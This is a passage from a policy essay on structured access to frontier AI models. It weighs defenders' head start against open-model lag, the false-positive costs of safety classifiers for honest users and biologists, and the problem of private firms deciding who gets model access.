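If open models trail closed ones by four months and nothing limits their release, a company that restricts an ability for a year gains no more than one that restricts it for four months. The longer restriction would be worthwhile only if open models were also delayed, and that delay would have to apply to developers in China as well as in the United States. Restrictions may lengthen the lag somewhat by making distillation harder, but nobody knows in advance how long the lag will be.

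Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so an equivalent model would have become publicly available in early August with a four-month lag, or in early November with a seven-month lag. Anthropic itself released a public version sooner than either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this release came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. Classifiers continued to restrict the model's hacking ability after the release.

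A four-month head start can still be valuable to defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or some 200 each in eight weeks. Without a head start for defenders, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day.

Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found. A partner that could repair ten a week would need 20 weeks to repair 200, a little longer than the four months. Volunteers who maintain free software have even less capacity. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help such volunteers secure their programs, which suggests that it also sees repair as a bottleneck.

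For software, then, giving defenders a short period of exclusive access seems well worthwhile, but four months is worth much less in biology. The forecasters also based their hopes for safeguards in biology partly on screening orders for synthetic genetic material. Unlike a model's refusal, screening still works when the attacker has an open-weight model.

### The cost to honest users

Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Malicious users are so rare that most of the people affected were almost certainly honest. If one session in 100,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, they would flag about 5,000 harmless sessions for each malicious one. Anthropic called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

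The safeguards have since become more precise. By Anthropic's own measurements, reported in *Made with Fable 5.1*, those in the version released in September intervened about 60% less often for security reasons in the company's programming tool. This is partly because Anthropic now lets the public use the model to find flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. Anthropic also found that harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology triggered the safeguards 85% less often.

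Professional biologists have gained less. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the Fable models still block professional biology and drug development, so most researchers in those fields have to use the weaker Opus models. In June Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get Mythos 5 within weeks, but by 1 September it had enrolled only the first participants in its programme. Mythos 5.1 also went only to American organisations at first.

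If the models are as useful as Anthropic claims, the delay holds back research significantly. The company says Mythos 5 helped its own specialists do parts of drug design about ten times faster. Nobody can say whether the restrictions prevented anything worse than the delay, because prevented attacks cannot be counted. The laboratory trial of 2025 found no clear benefit to novices, so the case for blocking biological uses rests mostly on what newer models may do for people with more skill. A verification programme could give many more biologists access without opening the models to everyone.

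### Private firms as judges

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By then, more than 200 companies and governments had access. Those left out had to defend themselves with weaker tools, and a large bank has more resources to lobby for access than a rural hospital.

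The companies that decide who gets access also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells a security product built on Mythos 5.1, so when a small security firm applies to use the same model, Anthropic is judging a possible competitor. There is no evidence that it has rejected anyone for this reason, but an outsider would struggle to find out.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power. He replied that open release gives people the freedom to use a technology but no say in how anyone else uses it. He also doubted that open release helps the weak most. When handcuffs become widely available, the police gain more than other people, because only the police may arrest anyone. Likewise, an employee can't simply start using surveillance software on her boss.

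The reply is only partly convincing. A hospital with an open-weight model can carry on after a company turns it away, and independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission. Shevlane argues more convincingly that the developer needn't be the one to decide. He suggests that a government could set the standards, or that a central body could host models from many developers and decide who gets which abilities. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested more narrowly that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of that kind.

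Government involvement is also a danger, because American officials already help choose who gets the most powerful hacking tools, and a foreign electricity company has no say in who those officials are. A panel that included specialists from several countries could hear appeals under published rules and answer urgent ones within days, since Anthropic already aims to decide its simplest applications in two days.
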